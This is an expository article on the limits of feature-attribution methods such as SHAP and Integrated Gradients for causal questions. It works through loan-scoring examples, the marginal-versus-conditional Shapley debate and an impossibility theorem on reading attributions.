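# Limits of feature-attribution explanations for causal reasoning about AI systems

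## What feature attributions are and what a causal question asks

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a number for its contribution to that prediction. A feature is one input variable, such as an applicant's income or one pixel of an X-ray. The best-known methods are SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input. They spread in the late 2010s, when the most accurate models (neural networks and large collections of decision trees) had become too complicated for anyone to tell a feature's role from the parameters. Some of the demand came from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) mentions the notices that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants they refuse.

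People often use feature attributions to answer causal questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from cancer research in which a team computed attributions for the eligibility criteria of clinical trials and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That is a claim about what would happen if trial designers dropped a criterion. Whether attributions can support such claims depends on what they measure and what the causal question is about.

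### Splitting one prediction among features

Mathematically, a model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers, one per feature, and returns an output such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. An attribution for the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is a list of $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$.

The output of a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, is easy to divide among its features. Chen and colleagues point out that feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i x_i$ when its value is compared with zero. Compared with another reference value $x'_i$, it contributes $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Most attribution methods need a baseline, which is the reference input or distribution of reference inputs. Dividing the output is harder when features interact, because the effect of one then depends on the value of another and part of the output can't be assigned to either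 alone.

Take a bank that scores applicants on two features, monthly income $I$ in thousands of euros and monthly debt repayments $D$ in hundreds of euros:

$$f(I, D) = 50 + 10I - 12D + ID.$$

The last term is the interaction. Because of it, an extra hundred euros of repayments lowers an applicant's score by $12 - I$ points, so debt reduces the score more for people who earn less. The bank lends at a score of 55 or more. One applicant earns 2,000 euros and repays 300, so her score is 40 and the bank refuses her. The baseline is a typical customer, who earns 4,000 euros, repays 100 and scores 82. An attribution has to split the difference of −42 points into a part for income and a part for debt.

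An obvious way to do it is to start from the typical customer and swap in the applicant's values one at a time.

| Values taken from the applicant | Input $(I, D)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 1) | 82 |
| income | (2, 1) | 60 |
| debt | (4, 3) | 66 |
| both | (2, 3) | 40 |

Swapping income first lowers the model's output by 22 points, and then swapping debt lowers it by another 20. In the other order, debt lowers it by 16 and income by 26. Neither order is preferable, so the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over both, giving −24 for income and −18 for debt.

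The general formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Chen and colleagues use the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up, and each employee's share is the average difference that his or her presence makes. For a model, the features are the employees. A value function $v(S)$ says what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and feature $i$ receives

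$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket holds the change that feature $i$ makes on joining $S$. The fraction in front, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the features line up in random order. With two features each fraction is ½, which gives $\phi_I = \tfrac12(60 - 82) + \tfrac12(40 - 66) = -24$ and $\phi_D = \tfrac12(66 - 82) + \tfrac12(40 - 60) = -18$, as before.

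Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the version called SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Earlier researchers had already applied Shapley's formula to models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable. Their baseline is a population instead of one typical customer, so $v(S)$ becomes an average over possible values of the missing features. The user must decide whether the distribution of those values should depend on the known ones. Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, beyond which software samples the sets or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

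Two properties of these numbers matter for everything that people later try to do with them. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline. In the notation of Bilodeau and colleagues, with $\mu$ for the baseline distribution,

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

When the baseline is a single customer, the average is just that customer's score, and indeed $-24 - 18 = 40 - 82$.

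Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The loan score is the sum of a part without interaction, $50 + 10I - 12D$, and the product $ID$. The part without interaction gives income −20 and debt −24. The product gives income −4 and debt +6, which is positive because repayments multiply income in that term. The totals are −24 for income and −18 for debt, as before. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" for a different condition, which applies only to models without interactions. It requires each feature to receive the attribution it would receive if its own term were the whole model. Income's −20 is an example, since $10 \times (2 - 4)$ does not depend on debt.

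### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The other large group of methods starts from calculus. The gradient method sets

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j},$$

the rate at which the output changes as feature $j$ moves slightly and the other features stay put. For the refused applicant the rates are $10 + D = 13$ points per thousand euros of income and $I - 12 = -10$ points per hundred euros of repayments. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers and produced maps of the areas in a picture that count towards a given label.

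A gradient needs no baseline, and gradients do not in general add up to anything in particular. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted a method that kept the convenience of gradients and accounted for the whole difference from a baseline. Their motivating example is a function of one variable that climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output has risen by 1 since the baseline $x = 0$. Integrated Gradients therefore collects the gradient at every point of the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

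$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, this gives 1. The income gradient rises steadily from 11 to 13 along the line from the typical customer to the applicant and averages 12. Income differs by −2, so its attribution is −24. The debt gradient averages −9 and debt differs by +2, so debt's attribution is −18.

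These values match the Shapley values, but only because the loan score's one interaction is a simple product. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley formula gives each feature ½. They found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

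Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness and linearity. Other researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 claims that it is the only method with such properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of conditions that, within a defined class of methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

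### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions have their own mathematics, developed mostly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts these questions into three levels.

Association is about how observing one thing changes the probability of another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its till receipts. This is written as the conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$. Intervention is about the result of an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. The shop can't work this out from past receipts, because customers react to the new price, and circumstances may have been quite different when the price was high before. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a past case, such as whether my headache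 would have stopped without the aspirin. Even a controlled trial of aspirin can't answer this, since nobody can have the same headache again without the tablet. Pearl claims that answering a question at one level of this hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one, however much data is available from lower levels.

The do-operator denotes an intervention. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, overriding whatever normally determines it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a value and setting it with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A reading of zero is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but forcing the needle to zero does nothing to the boiler, so $P(\text{pressure} \mid do(\text{reading} = 0))$ equals $P(\text{pressure})$.

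To work out such quantities one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, that say how each variable comes about from its direct causes and from noise,

$$x_i := f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, \varepsilon_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes and $\varepsilon_i$ for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

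Kaddour and colleagues borrow an example of Pearl's. The season affects how much it rains and how long a farmer runs the sprinkler, and both rain and sprinkler make the pavement slippery. Write $t$ for season, $d$ for sprinkler, $r$ for rain and $s$ for slipperiness. Finding the sprinkler on, and turning it on, then lead to different distributions:

$$P(t, r, s \mid d) = P(t \mid d)\,P(r \mid t)\,P(s \mid d, r),$$
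$$P(t, r, s \mid do(d)) = P(t)\,P(r \mid t)\,P(s \mid d, r).$$

Only the factor for the season has changed. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, unless the observer has just switched it on.

The same small graph shows the three positions a third variable can take between two others. The season is a confounder of sprinkler and rain, a common cause that makes them correlated (here, negatively) although neither affects the other. Rain is a mediator between season and pavement, a step on the way from cause to effect. Slipperiness is a collider, a common effect of sprinkler and rain. Knowing the value of a common effect creates a link between its causes. For example, if we know the pavement is slippery, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain much more likely.

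Confounders are the usual reason why seeing and doing give different answers, and the size of the difference can be startling. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives an expensive treatment mostly to very ill patients and a cheap one mostly to healthier patients, when the two work equally well. Put numbers to it. Half the patients are very ill; 80% of the very ill and 20% of the others get the expensive treatment; the very ill recover 30% of the time and the others 90%, on either treatment. Among patients on the expensive treatment 42% recover, against 78% on the cheap one. With $Z$ for how ill the patient is, the formula for the effect of an intervention is

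$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z),$$

and it gives 60% for both treatments. The formula holds because illness is the only common cause in the story. That assumption comes from the graph, and Pearl notes that in a three-variable graph like this one the data can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Three things "why was I refused?" can be about

A causal question about an AI system must also specify whether it is about the model as an input-output function, the world that produced the data, or the computation inside the model. The refused applicant could be asking about any of the three.

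She may want to know how the score depends on the numbers in her application. This question concerns only the function $f$. If the form had shown repayments of 150 euros instead of 300, the score would have been exactly 55 and the bank would have lent. If it had shown an income of 4,000 with the same repayments, the score would have been 66. A clerk who mistypes a figure makes this kind of change, an input intervention, which changes a number fed to the model but leaves the world as it is. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use different symbols for a person's true features and the values plugged into the algorithm. They argue that the plugged-in values are causes of the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features.

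Or she may be asking about her life. Would the bank have lent to her if she had kept her better-paid job? Her income would then really have been higher, and so, perhaps, would other things have been different, because people who earn more borrow less. This is a world intervention, and working it out takes a structural causal model of the world as well as $f$. Suppose that repayments follow

$$D := 3 - 0.5\,I + U,$$

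where $U$ stands for everything else that affects a person's debts, does not depend on income and averages zero. Kaddour and colleagues set out Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction infers the noise from what happened: with $I = 2$ and $D = 3$, the applicant's $U$ must be 1, so she repays a hundred euros more than most people on her income. Action sets $I$ to 4. Prediction runs the equations again, which gives $D = 2$ and a score of 74.

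So the answer to "what if her income had been 4,000?" is 66 if only the entry on the form changes and 74 if her actual income changes. If a policy raised a randomly chosen customer's income to 4,000, the expected score would be 82, since a random customer does not share her $U$. The 82 is the interventional answer, one level below the counterfactual in Pearl's hierarchy.

A causal question about the world need not involve the model's score. The bank presumably built its model to predict who will fail to repay, and someone may ask whether low income causes default or whether something else, such as illness, causes both. Causation in the world can even run in the opposite direction from the model's computation. A diagnostic model, for example, takes symptoms as inputs and predicts the disease, even though the disease causes the symptoms.

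The remaining possibility is that she wants to know what the bank's computer did, step by step, to get from her data to 40. The formula for $f$ does not settle this. One program could calculate the four terms $50$, $10I$, $-12D$ and $ID$ and add them up. Another could calculate

$$(I - 12)(D + 10) + 170,$$

which is the same function in another arrangement. For the applicant it multiplies −10 by 13 and adds 170. The two programs agree on every input, yet their parts differ. An engineer can overwrite the interaction term in the four-term program with zero and watch the score drop to 34, while the other program has no such term to overwrite. In a neural network the corresponding parts are the activations of its units, and a question about why the system did what it did is often a question about them.

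Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give such networks the same attributions, and they call this condition implementation invariance. Training can arrive at different parameters for the same function by accident, and they did not want this to change the attributions. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a value function computed from $f$ all meet the condition. Both versions of the bank's program receive −24 for income and −18 for debt.

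### Attribution, interpretability and explanation

Writers on explainable AI often use these three words interchangeably. Sarpong and Commey distinguish them, and the loan score shows why that is useful. Interpretability is a property of a model, the degree to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. The loan score is highly interpretable because anyone who can multiply can check it, whether or not anyone has computed Shapley values for it. Attribution is the narrow task of breaking one prediction into a number per feature, which people can do for any model, however opaque.

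Explanation is a broader term than attribution. It also covers rules ("the bank refuses everyone below 55"), similar past cases, and accounts in terms of concepts that people already have. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) note in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that one common type, the counterfactual explanation, is the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's prediction, which is quite distinct from a counterfactual in the causal sense. If the applicant's income stays as it is, the smallest such change is to enter repayments of 150 euros, and finding it requires only $f$. The score of 74 is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, and calculating it required an equation for how people come to have debts.

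## What it means to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula requires $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, but models have no such output. The bank's program multiplies income by debt, so it can't score an applicant who leaves either field blank. Anyone computing Shapley values therefore has to fill in the missing values. When the baseline was a single typical customer, they came from him. With a whole population as the baseline, there are two main ways to fill them in, and these can give different answers about which feature mattered more.

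### Two ways to fill the blanks

Write $x_S$ for the applicant's values on the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features, which vary across the population. The marginal expectation draws the missing features from the population without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S}.$$

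The conditional expectation draws them only from people who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S}.$$

The two formulas differ only in the density. Both give the average prediction when no features are known and $f(x)$ when all are, so completeness holds either way. When some but not all are known, the formulas agree only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note.

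Income and debt are not independent. Suppose a third of the bank's customers earn 2,000 euros a month and the rest earn 5,000, and that repayments follow the earlier equation $D := 3 - 0.5\,I + U$. Let $U$ be 1 for a third of the customers at each income and −0.5 for the others. The bank then has four kinds of customer, and the refused applicant is the kind with an income of 2,000 euros and $U = 1$.

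| Share of customers | Income $I$ | Repayments $D$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| 2/9 | 2 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 2/9 | 5 | 1.5 | 89.5 |
| 4/9 | 5 | 0 | 100 |

The average score is 81. For the applicant, the two value functions come to:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81 | 81 |
| income | 60 | 50 |
| debt | 66 | 40 |
| both | 40 | 40 |

The gap is widest when only the debt is known. Everyone who repays 300 euros earns 2,000, so the conditional expectation averages over people just like the applicant and gives 40. The marginal expectation combines her repayments with the incomes of all customers. Two thirds of its weight falls on a combination that no customer at this bank has, an income of 5,000 with repayments of 300, which would score 79.

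From these values, the Shapley formula gives −23.5 for income and −17.5 for debt with marginal expectations, and −15.5 for income and −25.5 for debt with conditional ones. Both pairs add up to 40 − 81 = −41. The model, the applicant and the population are the same, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from income to debt.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because the conditional distribution is usually unknown, their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, draws the missing features independently of the known ones, which they justified as an approximation. The software therefore calculates a different quantity from the one in the definition. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as a defect of the software, warned that Kernel SHAP "may give a completely wrong answer" for dependent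 features, and built estimators of the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues replied the same year that the definition was wrong and the software already calculated the right quantity.

### The causal argument for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, and a feature's contribution as the effect of changing those inputs. On this view, $v(S)$ describes an intervention that sets the known features, those in $S$, to the applicant's values. The missing features take whatever values they would have had anyway.

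Such an intervention breaks the dependence between the features it sets and the missing ones. In normal use, the income field contains the customer's real income, which is correlated with their debt. If a clerk types 2 into that field for every customer, the entry carries no information about the customer, and the distribution of the debt field stays the same. The missing features also stay correlated with one another, because the intervention doesn't change them.

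From this it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the output of the system. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. This is the same adjustment formula that corrected the comparison of the expensive and the cheap treatment, with the remaining inputs in the place of illness. For the treatments, the formula depended on an assumption about the world. Here the only causal knowledge it takes is that inputs determine the output, and that is true of any program of this kind.

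Their example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores its second feature. Both features are binary and always equal, and each of the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) turns up half the time. For the input (1, 1):

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectations the unused feature receives

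$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14,$$

as much as the feature that the model uses. With marginal expectations it receives $\tfrac12(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$, and $x_1$ gets the full ½.

This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who never changes the result gets nothing because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, the condition applies to $v$ and not to $f$. Knowing $x_2$ changes the conditional $v$, since it reveals $x_1$. Aas and colleagues write that non-zero credit for a feature without influence "would be very odd", but the version they recommend can give such credit.

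Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already described this failure and found it in a small real case. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the ten, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking with these values whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

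A critic can reject the causal argument's step of defining $v(S)$ by an intervention, because Shapley's mathematics doesn't require it. Aas and colleagues interpret $v(S)$ as the best prediction of the output for someone who knows only $x_S$, which under the usual squared-error standard is the conditional expectation. An observer who learns that $x_2 = 1$ can be certain that the output is 1, so giving $x_2$ a quarter is reasonable if credit goes to features that help an observer predict the output. The conditional value function treats a missing feature as one an observer doesn't know, while the interventional value function treats it as one an experimenter hasn't set.

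### Inputs that no person could have

The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Suppose a model whose features include age and years of employment makes a prediction about an 8-year-old. When only the age is known, the marginal expectation draws years of employment from the whole population, so the average includes 8-year-olds who have worked for 20 years. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, argue that a model's outputs for feature combinations absent from its training data have little practical relevance, and they credit Aas and colleagues with identifying the issue.

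Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They illustrate it with handwritten digits, where keeping some pixels of one image and filling in the rest from another produces a picture that isn't a digit.

Frye and colleagues also tested whether the marginal version leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest Shapley values. The marginal version was wrong a quarter of the time when there was very little noise, and two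 thirds of the time at the highest noise level they tried. The conditional version made far fewer errors. The marginal version does worse because it fills in features from other points, which mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and creates new outliers.

One reply is to distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program. No eight-year-old has worked for 20 years, but a clerk can type an age of 8 and 20 years of work into a form, and the program will return a score. An explanation of how the program's output depends on its inputs should therefore cover strange inputs too. The marginal values reflect how the outlier detector actually responded to the mixed points.

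This reply is right about the function. But a trained model's behavior far from its training data is partly an accident of training, and few people check it. Marginal attributions can therefore depend heavily on outputs that no real case would produce.

Frye and colleagues show that if people's other features determine their sex, a developer can make a model's marginal Shapley value for sex zero without changing how the model treats any real person. The developer replaces the sex input with a formula in those other features. In practice the other features needn't determine sex perfectly. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The resulting model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, its marginal value for sex was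 zero, while the conditional values for the two models were similar.

This case and the diabetes model mislead in opposite directions. Marginal values can make a model seem to ignore a forbidden feature that it has rebuilt from other information, while conditional values can make a model seem to use a feature that it doesn't use at all. Which kind an auditor should use depends on whether the rule forbids the program to read a field or forbids its decisions to track what the field records.

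### Which question each version answers

Experiments have not settled which definition is right, because each side measured errors against its own. Aas and colleagues ran simulations in which the "true" Shapley values were the conditional ones. In their simplest setting, a linear model with three features, Kernel SHAP did worse than all of their estimators once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but they took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. For a linear model, marginal Shapley values equal this expression whatever the correlations, so they could differ from it only through sampling error, while conditional values could also differ because of correlations. Both sets of results are still useful for showing how large the disagreement can get.

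The difference can be large on real data too. Aas and colleagues fitted a model of mortgage default to 28 features of people's bank accounts and sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, their method attributed the largest increase in predicted risk to the same group to which Kernel SHAP attributed the largest decrease.

Frye and colleagues derive what conditional values measure when the model is very good. If $f$ gives the true probability of an outcome $y$ for every input, then

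$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \int p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the model, only a measure of how well the known features predict the outcome in the data. One check of this used survey data on drug use, with ten yes-or-no features, to predict whether people had taken LSD. A separate model was trained on each of the $2^{10}$ subsets of features, and the gains in accuracy were divided among the features by Shapley's formula. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten.

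Conditional values describe association, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. They suit a user who wants to know which features carry information about the model's predictions among real people, or about the outcome if the model is accurate. Marginal values suit a user who wants to know what the program does with the numbers it receives. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes much the same contrast when it criticises marginal methods for overemphasising a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure, though this is a fault only if the user wants to know about the latter.

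Researchers haven't agreed on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one and leaves the marginal version aside. But Jullum and colleagues, who favour conditional values, found that almost all other software packages compute only marginal ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also treats the marginal version as the common one and notes that the widely used Python package shap implements it. Readers who see "SHAP value" in a report can't tell from the name which version it is.

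### One formula, many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of versions in use makes the uniqueness result for Shapley values meaningless. The theorem determines how to divide the credit for a given $v$, but not which $v$ to use. Besides the conditional version, they discuss Baseline Shapley, which takes missing values from a single reference input, and Random Baseline Shapley, which averages this over many reference inputs and is the same as the marginal version. Other researchers retrain the model on every subset of features.

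Baseline Shapley with the typical customer as the reference gave −24 for income and −18 for debt, close to the marginal values for the whole population. Choosing a different reference customer would have changed these numbers.

A user who has settled on the conditional version still has choices to make, because the data rarely show the conditional distribution directly. Suppose incomes and repayments are recorded to the cent and no other customer shares either of the applicant's exact values. Then conditioning on either feature leaves only her, so $v(S)$ is 40 for every set $S$ except the empty one. The feature that comes first in the order receives the entire −41 and the other receives nothing, so each averages −20.5 over the two orders. These attributions depend on the model only through her score and the average score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise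 to the diabetes data would likewise give all ten features identical attributions.

The remedy is to count people with similar values as matches, but someone has to decide how similar they must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, and the attributions changed with the setting. Aas and colleagues instead fitted various statistical models of how the features depend on each other. In one ten-feature simulation, their methods all estimated the same conditional values, but the average error ranged from 0.199 to 0.526, compared with 1.182 for Kernel SHAP.

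Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, for which they prove a uniqueness result in terms of $f$ itself. They object to averaging over a population partly because it can give unequal attributions to features that play the same role in the function. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 with probability $p$, and the second with probability $q$. At the input (2, 2), the first feature receives $1 - p$ and the second $1 - q$, although $f$ is symmetric in the two. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since a value farther from its average contributes more to an unusual output. If $p$ is 0.9, a 2 on the first feature is common. Whether the two features matter equally at (2, 2) again depends on what the user wants to compare the input with.

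"Importance" is therefore an incomplete description of a Shapley value. In the example with two identical features, the importance of $x_2$ is ¼ or 0 even though the model and distribution are fully known, and no further fact could settle which is correct. Anyone who claims that one feature is more important than another needs to specify the baseline and whether importance means use by the program or information about its output.

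### Two meanings of "interventional"

Because of the causal argument, many papers call the marginal version "interventional". *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses "interventional SHAP" as another name for the random-baseline method. But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional baseline" for a different procedure, which needs a causal graph of the features because it draws the missing ones from $p(x_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S))$.

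The two meanings give different average scores in the bank example. If a clerk enters an income of 2,000 for every customer, the average score is 60, because the customers' debts don't change. If every customer's income really became 2,000, they would borrow more, as the equation for $D$ describes, and the average score would be 50. The marginal version gives 60 because its do-operator changes only the income entered on the form.

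The conditional version also gives 50, but only because nothing in this story affects both income and debt. It gives the wrong figure when the known feature is debt. If every customer actually came to repay 300 euros, incomes would not change, and the average score would be 66. The conditional expectation is 40, because customers who repay that much are the ones with low incomes. The marginal version gives the right figure here, but only by coincidence. Neither version uses information about which feature causes which, so neither is reliable for world interventions.

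Günther and colleagues say that interventional SHAP values are commonly misinterpreted as insight into real-world relationships, statistical or causal. The marginal version supports, at most, claims about the average effects of intervening on the model's inputs. The applicant's −23.5 for income is the mean of two such effects. Entering her income for all customers lowers the average score by 21 points, and doing so after entering her repayments for all of them lowers it by 26. Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem on how much she can infer from such a mean about a single change to her own form.

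## Whether an attribution shows how the model responds to change

Take the model $f(x) = x^2 - x$, which has a single feature, and explain its output at $x = 1$ with a baseline that is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The output at 1 is 0. The average output on the baseline is ⅓, because $x^2$ averages ⅓ and $x$ averages 0. Completeness then leaves only one possible attribution:

$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X) = 0 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac13.$$

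The slope at 1 is $2x - 1 = +1$, so raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. A user who wants a higher output might lower the feature slightly because of the minus sign, which would reduce the output. The attribution is calculated correctly, but it compares the output at 1 with an average over the whole interval, and the user needs to know how the output changes near 1.

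The sign of an attribution can mislead even in a linear model, where the marginal Shapley value of feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. If a score rises with income, income gets a negative attribution for customers who earn less than average and a positive one for those who earn more, yet a higher income would raise every customer's score. Dividing the attribution by the difference between the customer's income and the average gives back $\beta_j$, but no such correction exists for richer models.

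### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$ from its current value while the other features stay fixed. Her null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and her alternative that it falls. She applies a rule $h$ that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule can be arbitrarily complex and can also use the input and the baseline.

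Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ the set for which the alternative is. Specificity is the probability of rightly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of rightly rejecting it. Both are measured on the model where the rule does worst:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\phi(f)).$$

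Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects at random with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method does better:

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

"Linear" here has its narrower meaning, the condition on models without interactions. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

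The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature is continuous, and part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single data point outside that range can be enough. Second, the class of possible models includes models that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks, a standard kind of neural network, are piecewise linear, and large ones can reproduce any function of this type.

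Two hypothetical banks illustrate the proof. Both score applicants on income alone, their customers' incomes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 4,000 euros, and each bank's score follows a straight line between the incomes listed.

| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at bank A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Score at bank B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

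The average score is 60 at both banks. An applicant who earns 3,000 also scores 60 at both, so her attribution is zero at both. If she entered 4,000 instead, she would score 70 at bank A and 50 at bank B. A rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both banks. If $h(0)$ is the rule's output for an attribution of zero, its specificity is at most $1 - h(0)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(0)$, so the two sum to at most 1.

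Other attributions are just as easy to produce. Suppose bank A gave people with no income 110 points instead of 70, with the score falling in a straight line to 50 at an income of 2,000. The average would rise to 70 and the applicant's attribution would fall to −10. If people with no income got 30 points, the average would be 50 and her attribution +10. Her score at any income between 2,000 and 4,000 would be the same in all these cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that changing a model away from the input in this way can always produce any desired attribution, whatever the model's behaviour near the input. For models with several features, they add up one such curve per feature. Linearity makes each feature's attribution depend only on its own curve, and completeness then determines the value.

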